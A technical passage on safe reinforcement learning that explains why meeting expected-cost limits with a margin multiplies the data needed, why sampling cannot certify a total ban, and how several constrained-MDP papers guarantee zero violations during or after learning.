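The ratio between the two sample requirements is 1/m², where m = (1 − γ)ζ is the margin in normalised cost. To be sure of meeting the limit, the learner has to aim for a slightly tighter one. Mixing in the safest policy with weight Δ/m can lower expected cost by Δ, and it loses at most Δ/m of normalised reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To keep that loss within ε, the learner can tighten the limit by at most εm. It must therefore estimate costs to within about εm instead of ε, which takes about 1/m² times as many samples because the error is inversely proportional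 to the square root of the number of samples.

If the safest policy has zero cost, the margin equals the limit. A limit of 0.45 then multiplies the data required by about 5, a limit of 0.1 by 100 and a limit of 0.01 by 10,000. For a total ban the margin is zero, and the bound gives no finite data requirement. Sampling alone cannot certify that a ban is met. If an action causes harm once in a million uses, a million independent trials will show no harm with probability 37%. The designer also needs outside knowledge of what the action can do.

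The same pattern appears in later work on other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict-feasibility bound for long-run averages that also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the simulator, so the agent has to learn by acting. For runs of H steps, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² runs under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. The zero-violation guarantee covers the policy the algorithm returns, but not those it tries while learning.

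*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to the learning process. With high probability, every policy that the algorithm runs meets all the limits, and the shortfall in performance shrinks as 1/√T over T runs. The algorithm estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, and it runs a new policy only if the pessimistic cost estimates are within the limits. It starts from a policy that meets every limit by some margin and whose costs are known, such as a cautious rule-based driving program. If the costs are unknown, the algorithm can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If the policy is unknown too, the algorithm has to search for one, and the total violation stays below a constant instead of being zero.

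"Zero violation" in these papers means that a policy's expected cost stays within its limit, so individual runs may still exceed it. The same is true of the limits that Li and colleagues place on single steps, which apply to the expected cost at that step. The guarantees also require a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, so they don't cover a total ban on a nonnegative cost, where the limit is zero.
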